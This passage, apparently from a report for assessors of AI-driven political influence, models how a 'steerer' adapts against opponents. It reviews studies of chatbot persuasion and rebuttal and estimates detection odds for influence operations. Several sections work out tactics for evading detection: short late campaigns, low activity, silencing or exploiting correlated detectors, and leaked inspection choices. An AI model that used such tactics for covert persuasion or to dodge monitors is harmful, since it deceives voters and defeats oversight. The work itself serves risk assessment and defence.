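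Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and the players forgot quickly. With longer memories and less directly opposed interests, it often cycled or became chaotic because of how the players learned. In the most irregular games, the probability of a move could fall as low as 10⁻⁷², and the same move could later dominate play for a while. Payoffs changed little for long stretches and then fluctuated wildly. In some games play looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly settled, so a long period of disorder did not prove that it would last.

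A steerer's ability to predict chaotic play depends on the dimension of the chaos, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe the motion. If the dimension is low, a careful observer can search the record for moments that resemble the present and see what happened next. If it is high, close matches are too rare for any realistic amount of data to contain enough of them. Galla and Farmer found high-dimensional chaos in many of their games, and conjectured that some games cannot be learned by any method that works from past play.

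Two players with exactly opposed interests are the most favourable case, but politics usually has more players. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the work to any number of players. The range of conditions in which play settles on a single outcome shrinks towards nothing as players are added. Zero-sum games between two players become chaotic only in the limit of very long memory, but with three or more players they are chaotic over a range of memory lengths. If the players' interests are partly aligned, the game usually has many possible resting points instead of chaos, and which one they reach depends on where they start.

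Most of these results come from calculation, because the simulations quickly become too large. A game with ten players and ten moves each needs a hundred billion payoffs. Sanders and colleagues checked their approximations against smaller games and found them reasonably accurate.

### How long a lesson lasts

These results limit how much feedback can help a steerer. Feedback shows how opponents are behaving now, so it helps only for the short time before that behaviour changes. The steerer can keep making corrections after that, but they will be based on outdated information.

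As a rough model, suppose a steerer takes L weeks to find a tactic that works, and opponents then take R weeks to learn how to neutralise it. If the steerer looks for a new tactic only after the old one has failed, it has a working tactic R/(L + R) of the time. With L = 3 and R = 9, that is 75 per cent. If opponents need only one week, it falls to 25 per cent. If the steerer then cuts its search to half a week, the share rises to 67 per cent. Quick learning therefore helps a steerer even against opponents who adapt, so assessors should take claims about an AI system's speed seriously and compare that speed with the opponents'. They should also ask how old the steerer's data are and whether opponents knew of the tactic when it was tested.

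Political opponents can be slow to adapt. A party may fight an entire election with the methods of the previous one, and a regulator may need a new law before it can act differently. In such cases, an opponent's behaviour may stay the same for longer than the campaign lasts.

Real players also may not learn as the models assume. Galla and Farmer's rule is a version of one that experimental economists have fitted to people's play in laboratory games. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, report that it matched the data better than rival rules in most cases. Galla and Farmer judged their settings to be roughly within the range seen in experiments, and thought real decisions might well fall near or inside the chaotic region. But the best-fitting settings vary a lot from game to game, and most of the experiments gave people only a few moves.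 Pangallo and colleagues think players probably also change how they learn during a game.

Another weakness is that Sanders and colleagues drew the games' payoffs at random and did not let the players confer, whereas politicians make deals, copy each other and have interests that last for decades. A typical random game may therefore be nothing like a typical election. The models are good reason to distrust a long extrapolation from a steerer's early success, but they are weak evidence that politics is chaotic. The rebate example doesn't depend on chaos, because it only requires voters and rivals to notice a pattern.

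### A defender who tosses a coin

Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. Suppose in each round a steerer uses one of two channels, A or B, and a defender has time to check only one. The steerer gets +1 for passing unseen and −1 for being caught. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

| Steerer's payoff | Defender checks A | Defender checks B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerer uses A | −1 | +1 |
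| Steerer uses B | +1 | −1 |

If the defender checks A with probability y, the steerer earns an average of −y + (1 − y) = 1 − 2y by using A and 2y − 1 by using B. If the defender checks A 70 per cent of the time, a steerer who notices can average 0.4 a round by always using B. At y = 0.5 both averages are 0, so every way of choosing between the channels also averages 0, even one based on a perfect psychological profile of the defender and a record of every earlier check. The defender's coin flip is independent of that information, so the steerer is caught half the time however intelligent it is.

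Tossing a coin is a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities so that nobody can predict the choice. The game is at equilibrium when both sides toss a coin. The steerer needs the coin as much as the defender does. Suppose the steerer instead learns from feedback in the simplest way, staying with a channel after passing unseen and switching after being caught. A defender who has worked out this rule can predict the channel every time, and the steerer's average drops from 0 to −1.

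Learning doesn't reliably lead players to this equilibrium. Pangallo and colleagues analysed games with the same structure, such as matching pennies, and found that players who adapt quickly tend to keep changing strategy in response to each other, in cycles or low-dimensional chaos. A player who spotted the cycle could exploit it, although the effort of forecasting, and other players doing the same, may cancel the advantage. A defender who reacts quickly to the last thing it caught lacks the guarantee that comes from deliberately choosing by coin toss.

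Few real defenders choose at random where to look. Regulators look where complaints come from, reporters follow tips, and both have habits and regular working hours. Randomising also has a drawback. If a steerer always uses A, a defender who flips a coin to decide whether to watch A catches half the attempts, while one who noticed the pattern would catch them all.

The guarantee fails if the defender's choice leaks. If the steerer learns in advance which channel the defender will check in one round out of five, it passes unseen and scores 1 in those rounds and averages 0 in the others, for an overall average of 0.2. An informant in the defender's office might therefore help the steerer much more than a very accurate model of how the defender thinks.

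The steerer's average of zero depends on the payoffs and the number of channels. If passing unseen is worth 3 and being caught still scores −1, the same coin gives the steerer an average of +1. With the original payoffs, ten channels and one check made at random, the average is +0.8. If only channel A is worth 3, an even coin is no longer the defender's best choice, because the steerer can average 1 by always using A. Checking A two-thirds of the time holds that average to one-third. A defender can also lower the steerer's average by hiring a second inspector or increasing the penalty for being caught.

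Even when the average is 0, about fifty attempts in a hundred rounds pass unseen. Whether the fifty that are caught offset them depends on the penalty for being caught, which is assumed to be 1 in this game.

### False readings and the Macron decoys

A steerer who corrects by feedback has to believe its measurements, and opponents can tamper with those. Go back to the simple loop in which a campaign repeatedly removes a fraction k of its measured gap. If opponents make the gap look e points smaller than it is, the loop becomes

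x(t+1) = x(t) − k·(x(t) − e)

It stops moving when the measured gap is zero, which leaves the real gap at e. A campaign that opponents have fooled by four points ends up four points short whatever the value of k, and better control only gets it there faster.

Platforms can produce this effect by limiting the reach of suspicious accounts without telling their owners, who go on counting posts that hardly anyone sees. The steerer's best protection is a measurement that opponents can't manipulate, such as an official vote count, but such measurements are usually slow. Checking a fast measurement takes time too. In the simple loop, one extra step of delay halves the strongest safe correction, so opponents benefit even when the steerer discovers the deception.

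Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign for the French presidency said it had used a similar tactic against hackers. According to *The Macron Leaks Operation* (2019), a post-mortem by the Atlantic Council and the French research institute IRSEM, hackers had been trying to steal the campaign's passwords since December 2016, and they got into the accounts of at least five of Macron's colleagues. The stolen files appeared online on Friday 5 May, two days before the final vote and hours before a 44-hour ban on campaigning. The timing was meant to leave Macron unable to reply.

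Macron's head of digital operations, Mounir Mahjoubi, said the campaign had prepared for a theft it wasn't sure it could prevent. In The Independent, he described "massively" creating false email accounts and filling them with false documents, so that the hackers would have to check what they had taken. IBTimes UK, in *Did Emmanuel Macron outsmart Russian hackers by planting fake information?*, adds that the campaign team reportedly also entered false data on the hackers' own password-stealing sites. "I don't think we prevented them. We just slowed them down," Mahjoubi said, according to the national security blog emptywheel.

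Decoys work by making the genuine documents around them harder to trust. If one document in five is false and a thief can't tell which, a story based on three unchecked documents has only a 51 per cent chance of using all real ones. The thief can check each document, drop the story or risk publishing a forgery.

The number of decoys is unclear, and the evidence for them comes from the campaign, which stood to gain from the claim even if it was false, because people who believed the leak contained forgeries had reason to doubt every page. emptywheel's *Macron's False Documents* (2017) points out that Mahjoubi seemed to give differing accounts of what was faked, and that his team had only 18 people, many of them busy making videos and other campaign material. In its first statement, reproduced in Lawfare's *The Macron Leaks*, the campaign said that authentic documents had been mixed with false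 ones to spread doubt. The post-mortem concludes that the hackers altered some files themselves after finding nothing incriminating in the originals. Forgeries from both sides were therefore probably in circulation, and voters had no easy way to tell them apart.

CSIS's *The Macron Leaks* gives the campaign's tactic much of the credit for defeating the leak, and reports that Mahjoubi's boast forced WikiLeaks to distance itself from the files it had promoted. Other explanations are at least as good. The electoral commission asked the media not to comment on the files before the vote, and most complied. The files contained no scandal, and Macron won by a landslide. WikiLeaks said on the night of the leak that the files had come out too late to change the result.

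Even a short delay helped the campaign, though, because the hackers had left themselves only two days before the vote. It took WikiLeaks until 31 July, twelve weeks after the vote, to publish its searchable archive of 21,075 emails, which it described as verified.

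## Measuring how much influence survives a reply

Some opponents set traps, as Macron's campaign said it did, but most reply openly, as when a rival party runs its own advertisement or a newspaper prints a correction. An assessor therefore needs to measure both how far a message moves opinion by itself and how much of that movement remains after the audience has heard the other side. Researchers have measured the first many times with AI chatbots. They have much less evidence on the second, and a good part of it concerns questions of fact, which are easier to settle than the question of how to vote.

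### Persuasion with nobody answering

Most of the experiments share a design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, have a text conversation with a chatbot instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group has no such conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 language models. The most persuasive model moved opinion by about 12 points. Two models were also tested with a fixed 200-word message, and they were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation. Telling a model to give facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring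 the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open-source model roughly as persuasive as a far larger commercial one. They had it draft at least twelve replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. A steerer's rivals can probably afford to build much the same tool. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which gives a rival something to attack.

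Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, mostly about ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
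| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

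The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The advantage may therefore shrink on any channel where people won't read long replies. The researchers didn't test speech or face-to-face canvassing, so the results are little evidence about either.

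The AI also raised more money than the canvassers. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

In September 2026, five to ten months later, the researchers contacted the participants again. The AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

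*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models of 2025 with campaign advertisements, using 19,145 participants. The chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents by 20.3 percentage points, and a video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and 5.9 for an advertisement tested in an earlier study. These points count people who crossed into support, so they aren't comparable with the average ratings above. In the second experiment, the effect was 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.8 for Grok 4. Asking for facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but the GPT models less so, so the 2025 finding about information may not hold for every model.

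In all of these studies, the chatbot was the only advocate the participant heard. During a real campaign, the same voter would also see the rival's advertisements and might get a message from the rival's chatbot the next morning. The experiments measure how much the chatbot persuades participants, but not how much of that effect remains after the rival replies.

### Eighty agents and no defenders

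*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates something more like a campaign, because its users also influence each other. Its forum had 200 simulated users, each a language model with a profile drawn from a real Reddit user's history. Eighty coordinated AI agents then joined and argued against the initial majority for 50 rounds.

| Topic and view promoted | Share holding it without the agents | With the agents | Change in points |
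|---|---|---|---|
| Against capitalism | 2.0% | 35.2% | +33.2 |
| For Brexit | 8.0% | 29.5% | +21.5 |
| Against abortion | 7.5% | 20.0% | +12.5 |
| Against feminism | 0.0% | 0.5% | +0.5 |

The same 80 agents had almost no effect on one topic but converted a third of the forum on another. An assessor who saw only the capitalism result would badly misjudge the feminism one.

He and colleagues also withdrew the agents early in a test on abortion. Withdrawing them at round 10 left the promoted view about 1 point higher at the end than it would otherwise have been, and withdrawing them at round 30 left it 5.5 points higher. They describe the round 30 result as equivalent to keeping the agents in until the end, which is hard to reconcile with the 12.5 points in their main results. Still, some of the shift outlasted the campaign because the simulated users kept persuading each other.

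No defender took part, and He and colleagues leave contests between attackers and defenders to future work. The simulated users may also be easier to sway than people. In another run, a single agent whose posts reached all 50 users raised the opposing share from 10.4 to 42.9 per cent, which is probably a larger shift than one persistent poster could cause in most small forums.

*Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026) also simulates attackers trying to polarise a network, but adds defences. Some defences assign particular users to argue back, and others make everyone harder to influence. Both kinds reduced the damage but generally did not return the network to its original state.

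### Two pushes on one opinion

A small model shows why a reply can erase one campaign and only dent another. Let opinion run from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly for), and treat it as a weighted average of what a person already thought and what they have since heard:

opinion = (A·x₀ + w·1 + v·0) / (A + w + v)

Here x₀ is the starting opinion and A is the anchor weight, which measures how much that opinion counts. The steerer pushes toward 1 with weight w, and the opponent pushes toward 0 with weight v. The table uses x₀ = 0.50 and A = 8.

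| Steerer's push | Opponent's push | Resulting opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.636 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.737 |

From a start of 0.50, the shift is (w − v) / 2(A + w + v), so equal pushes cancel and unequal pushes produce a smaller shift than the stronger side would get unopposed. A steerer who pushes three times as hard as the opponent keeps 61 per cent of the unopposed shift, and one who pushes ten times as hard keeps 85 per cent.

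The figures for debaters can be put into this formula to give a rough estimate. If opinion starts at 0.50, the AI's effect of 12.9 points corresponds to a push of about 2.8, and the debaters' 8.3 points to about 1.6. A participant who heard both would end up 4.8 points toward the AI's side. If the opponent used the same AI, the shift would be zero. Nobody has run either contest, so these are predictions of the model. They suggest that an assessor should worry less about how persuasive AI is than about whether one side has much more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI companies could create such a gap by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

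The effect of a push also fades. Suppose a push of 3 loses 60 per cent of its effect in a month, about what the 2025 experiments found. The remaining effect is then about that of a fresh push of 1, so an opponent with a third of the steerer's strength can roughly cancel it by waiting a month to respond.

However, the reply has to reach the same people. If a counter-push of 1 reaches only 30 per cent of those who received the push of 3, average opinion ends at 0.620, barely below the 0.636 it would have reached with no reply.

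### Experiments with a reply

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) tested how people respond to competing frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration. For example, a rally by an extremist group can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Some participants saw one frame, and others saw opposing frames in various combinations. Opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. But competition did not remove the influence of frames altogether, because a strong frame still outweighed a weak one, even when the weak one was repeated.

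That is a problem for a steerer who hopes to win by posting the same thing thousands of times, because repeating a poor argument adds little weight in the model. It is less of a problem for a chatbot that makes many different claims in one conversation, since the number of claims predicted the size of the effect in both of the large studies of AI persuasion.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman varied the time between opposing messages. Messages that people received together cancelled each other out. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

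Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied AI persuasion followed by AI rebuttal in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In their first experiment, 1,092 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a version of GPT-4o that would argue for almost anything. Among participants whose chatbot argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100. They then learned that the chatbot had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4.

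Here the reply did more than cancel the push, but it had advantages that few political opponents have. It came within minutes, reached every person who had been misled, and went unanswered, and the correcting chatbot addressed the particular claims each person had heard. A newspaper correction printed three weeks later has none of these advantages, and many people who believed the original story will never see it.

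*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the two sides spoke at the same time. Sixty-eight people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. In 448 sessions, a single chatbot argued for one answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right. In another 448, two chatbots running the same model argued for opposite answers. Accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with one chatbot and rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two.

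The breakdown is more useful to an assessor than the averages. The participants included people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who doubted it. Among those who accepted it and began with the right answer, about 60 per cent gave up that answer when one chatbot argued for the wrong one. The figures imply that only about 13 per cent did so when a second chatbot defended the right answer.

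The reply weakened honest persuasion too. When people in this group began with the wrong answer, a single chatbot arguing for the right one corrected about 78 per cent of them, but only about 43 per cent when an opponent was present. A reply from the same model removed most of the influence of a false case and somewhat less than half of the influence of a true one. The participants had references to consult and a question with a known answer. Neither side has that advantage in an argument over whether taxes are too high, so their influences may come closer to cancelling out.

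*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate also helps people, but not weaker AI models, correct themselves. Simulated voters may therefore be a poor guide to how real ones will respond to a reply.

### Attacking the messenger

An opponent doesn't have to answer the argument. It can tell people not to trust whoever is making it.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held a view that most economists reject, such as that rent control works well, and talked to ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favour the party they opposed. In the strong version of the warning, they also saw a photograph of Sam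 Altman, head of the company behind ChatGPT, with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, by 0.93 with the light warning and by 0.86 with the strong one. The light and strong warnings thus cut persuasion by 23 and 28 per cent respectively. The share of people who completely reversed their view fell from 34.4 per cent without a warning to 22.1 per cent with the strong one. People who saw the strong warning also wrote more and argued back more, though DiGiuseppe and Robison had wondered whether they would stop listening.

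A warning of a few sentences and a photograph takes less effort than a counter-campaign, but 72 per cent of the effect survived it. In the weighted-average model, a warning of that strength lowers the result of a push of 3 from 0.636 to 0.598, and a counter-push of 1 lowers it to 0.583. An opponent who does both lowers it to 0.544, leaving the steerer about a third of the original shift.

Two features of the experiment limit what an opponent can expect. First, the warning came before the conversation, so an opponent who learns of a campaign afterwards is too late to give one. Second, the chatbot was telling the truth, so the same attack would also work for a steerer who wanted people to ignore a fact-checker or an election official.

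A warning can also concern the chatbot's purpose instead of its politics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) examines 60 British policy questions on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60, by an estimated 2 points or more. A label had only a small effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether it presented itself as an AI or as a person. Learning that somebody wants something from them seems to put people on guard, but people running a covert campaign will not disclose that.

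### From a laboratory effect to votes

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, covering contacts such as door-to-door visits, phone calls and mail. Their best estimate is that these contacts have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. The experiments took place during real campaigns, so any effect had to survive both the rival's replies and the voter's existing loyalties.

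They found two rare exceptions. Contact persuaded people when a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and the campaign spent heavily on finding voters who might switch. Contact long before election day also seemed to work when researchers measured the result immediately, but that effect faded. Effects were easier to find in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels. Someone trying to sway a referendum therefore has a better chance than someone trying to change a presidential vote. Hardly any of these contacts resembled a 14-minute conversation with a chatbot, so the finding of no effect may not apply to AI.

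Chen and colleagues' 2025 study estimates the cost of getting people to talk to a persuasive chatbot. In its first experiment, a conversation with a chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later. The researchers then bought advertisements on Meta, which owns Facebook, inviting people to chat. They also calculated the price of hiring participants on Prolific, a survey site, and of showing a video advertisement on YouTube.

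| Route | Cost of one exposure | Persuaded per 10,000 exposures | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 5 | $100 |
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 500 | $74 |
| Chat, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 500 | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 500 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the YouTube advertisement because of an assumption about how much of each one's laboratory effect would survive in real life. Twelve experts estimated this for a video. Their median estimate was 14 per cent, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1 per cent, and applied no discount to the chatbot. With 14 per cent for both, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter and the cheapest chatbot about $340. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*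 (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in a journal, but its figures are still best read as a range within which either option can be cheaper.

Newer models, however, may lower the cost. If the 20.3-point effect that Chen and colleagues found in their comparison of leading models fades at the same rate as the older 13-point effect, the $74 route would cost about $47.

Scale limits the steerer more than price does. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, a million viewers would produce about 8,800 conversations and 440 persuaded people. If a rival's reply left the steerer with 61 per cent of the effect, as in the example with pushes of 3 and 1, the number persuaded would fall to about 270, and the $74 route would cost about $121 per persuaded person. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in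 the United States, which would yield 5,500 persuaded people if all of them took part.

Even these people have only changed their answer to a question about policy. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment from the summer of 2024 in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants' ratings of the candidate they opposed rose by a few points out of 100, and part of the change remained a month later. The change seldom altered how they planned to vote.

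Because the effects fade, a steerer has to hold most of the conversations in the last weeks before a vote, when rivals advertise most and attention is most expensive to buy. Repeated conversations might make an effect last longer, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the open questions.

All of these costs are for a steerer who has to find an audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. Someone who controlled what such a chatbot told them would pay almost nothing to reach them and could repeat the argument each time they came back. Rivals would not see the conversations, so they could not reply. Until somebody noticed, the one-sided results would therefore be the better guide to how much influence the steerer had.

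## Estimating the chance and timing of detection

Until somebody notices a steerer, it faces only passive resistance and whatever its rivals would have done anyway. An assessor needs to estimate how likely detection is and when it will come, because evidence that arrives after a vote can't change how people voted.

### Who notices, and from what evidence

Social media platforms see logins, devices and payments, and now show some of this information to the public. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian propaganda operation that used invented journalists. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, presented as an "American freelance writer", but Instagram's transparency page placed his account in Iran, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT*.

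Independent researchers mostly have only public posts, so they look for behaviour that unconnected people are unlikely to produce by chance. Before the 2024 US election, a researcher at Indiana University wrote in Fast Company that the signs include accounts posting in synchrony, promoting the same users, sharing identical links or images, or performing the same actions in the same order. He added that software for recognising AI-written text could not tell AI-run accounts from human ones in real conditions.

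AI developers, the newest detectors, can read what customers ask their models to write and compare it with what appears online. In one case, shown in Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026), six posts from six different X accounts matched a batch of comments generated by one banned ChatGPT account.

Operators also reveal their activities to developers through what they type or upload. In February 2026, CyberScoop described how a Chinese agency had uploaded its internal reports to ChatGPT. OpenAI found only one ChatGPT account, but the reports revealed an operation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar lapse. Iranian operators hid their location with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, then repeatedly told Anthropic's Claude models where they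 worked and what their jobs were.

A model's developer sees nothing when an operator runs the model on the operator's own computers, and only part of the work when the operator uses several companies' models. OpenAI reported more of this mixing in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

Journalists can follow money, company records and people. Rivals notice attacks quickly because they are the targets, but they also have a motive to accuse without evidence, so someone else usually has to confirm their claims. Insiders can see an operation directly. Lyudmila Savchuk took a job at Russia's Internet Research Agency in early 2015 and gave its documents to reporters, more than a year before the 2016 American election that made the agency famous. Twitter didn't publish its list of the agency's accounts until 2018. People can therefore know that an operation exists years before they know which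 posts came from it.

### How far the latest cases had spread

Developers often rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far the content has spread beyond the operators' own accounts. The first three of the table's five ratings come from Anthropic's September 2026 report. The other two come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published the following month, as quoted in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*.

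| Operation | What the operators used | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | 2 |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Invented personas and over 100 channels on Iranian platforms | 3 |
| Fake news favouring Bangladesh's Awami League | One man, 29 Claude accounts and automated videos | 3 |
| "Bogus Bylines", from Iran | Seven invented journalists | 4 |
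| "Dark Clark", from Russia | A fake research centre with real staff | 5 |

The two operations that spread furthest relied on real institutions or people. Bogus Bylines placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen real news outlets. Dark Clark hired people in Latin America who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing who they worked for. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* supports the high rating with evidence that politicians in several countries commented publicly on the campaign's claims. The Malaysian operation did not reach authentic communities even with a thousand fake accounts, so an assessor should ask whether a proposed AI system could recruit real institutions or people.

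Measuring how long detection took also requires a start date, which published reports seldom give. The Bogus Bylines articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026, so that operation lasted about fifteen months. Anthropic removed a network of around 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created in June and July 2025. On 11 September, the network's sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which was a sign of coordination. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the network was at least four months old when Anthropic stopped it.

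Seized documents are unreliable evidence of an operation's success. OpenAI found that the Russian operators had asked ChatGPT for incidents they could claim credit for without having caused them, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the operations' effectiveness. A manager who uses such reports to correct the campaign is also misled, even if no opponent has planted false information.

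An operation can also resume after it is exposed. Stop News, which OpenAI first exposed in 2024, had resumed by 2025. OpenAI counted 172 followers on the operation's main X account and about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but found no sign that anyone had shared the videos.

### A monthly chance of being caught

Suppose a detector has the same chance h of finding an operation each month. The chance that it succeeds within n months is

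1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 5 per cent, the operation has a 95 per cent chance of escaping detection in any one month and a 54 per cent chance of escaping it for twelve months, so the detector has a 46 per cent chance of finding it within a year. With m independent detectors, the operation has to escape all of them every month, so the exponent becomes m × n.

| Length of campaign | One detector | Three independent detectors |
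|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 37% |
| 6 months | 26% | 60% |
| 12 months | 46% | 84% |
| 24 months | 71% | 98% |

If a steerer silences two of the three detectors, the chance of detection within a year falls back from 84 to 46 per cent, even though the operation is no harder to see.

The 5 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real one well. The model is still useful for comparing campaigns. A referendum campaign that starts three months before the vote is much safer for the steerer than a two-year effort to change foreign policy, even when the methods and the detectors are the same.

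The delay between detection and publication makes short campaigns even safer for the steerer. If a newspaper needs two months to check its evidence, it can publish before the vote only what it detects in the first month of a three-month campaign. The chance of detection early enough to publish then drops from 14 to 5 per cent with one detector, and from 37 to 14 per cent with three. In a year-long campaign with one detector, the same delay lowers the chance only from 46 to 40 per cent. Because the effects of steering fade, a steerer already has reason to do most of its work in the last weeks, when detection helps opponents least.

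### Detectors that miss the same things

The 84 per cent figure assumes that detectors fail independently of one another. Real detectors often fail together because they look for similar signs, buy the same data and read each other's reports.

Suppose only half of all operations leave the kind of trace that detectors look for. Each detector has a 10 per cent chance per month of finding an operation that leaves a trace and no chance of finding one that doesn't, so its average chance in the first month is still 5 per cent. The chance of finding an operation within a year is then 36 per cent with one detector and 49 per cent with three, and adding more detectors of this kind cannot raise it above 50 per cent.

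When detectors share the blind spot just described, their failure to find a covert campaign is weaker evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the chance that a campaign is under way is initially 20 per cent. If three independent detectors find nothing in a year, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, but if the detectors share the blind spot, it falls only to about 11 per cent.

A single political change can also weaken several detectors that appear separate. Myers's *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation* reports that, under pressure from Republicans and later the Trump administration, Meta and other platforms cut the teams that policed election disinformation, and that the administration also dismantled the government teams doing related work.

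In other cases no single detector has enough evidence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform. Suppose a platform holds half the evidence and an AI developer holds the other half, and each independently has a 46 per cent chance of finding its half within a year. Even if they immediately share everything they find, they have only a 21 per cent chance of having both halves by the end of the year.

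Sharing information is often slower than that. Anthropic passes technical indicators to other companies, which helps them find the rest of an operation after the first discovery. But CNA's *Malaysia wants Anthropic to explain AI use in influence campaign* reports that the country's communications regulator was still asking Anthropic for clarification two months after the company published its findings about Malaysia.

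### Why activity matters

If each action has a chance q of giving an opponent usable evidence, and the steerer acts N times a month, the monthly chance of detection is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. In the table, q is one in 10,000.

| Actions per month | Chance of detection in a month | Within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 99.8% |

In this model, spreading the same 6,000 actions over a longer period changes when detection is likely but doesn't lower the total chance of it. A steerer who needs many corrections therefore takes a greater risk than one who needs only a few.

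The value of q may change as activity grows. Repetition should raise it by giving analysts more material to compare. But a large volume of posts can overwhelm a small team of investigators, and an action that looks exactly like an ordinary person's may leave almost no evidence. An assessor told that an AI system could run a million accounts should ask for an estimate of q, because even a q of one in a million per account per month gives a 63 per cent chance of detection in the first month.

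### Leaks and the number of people who know

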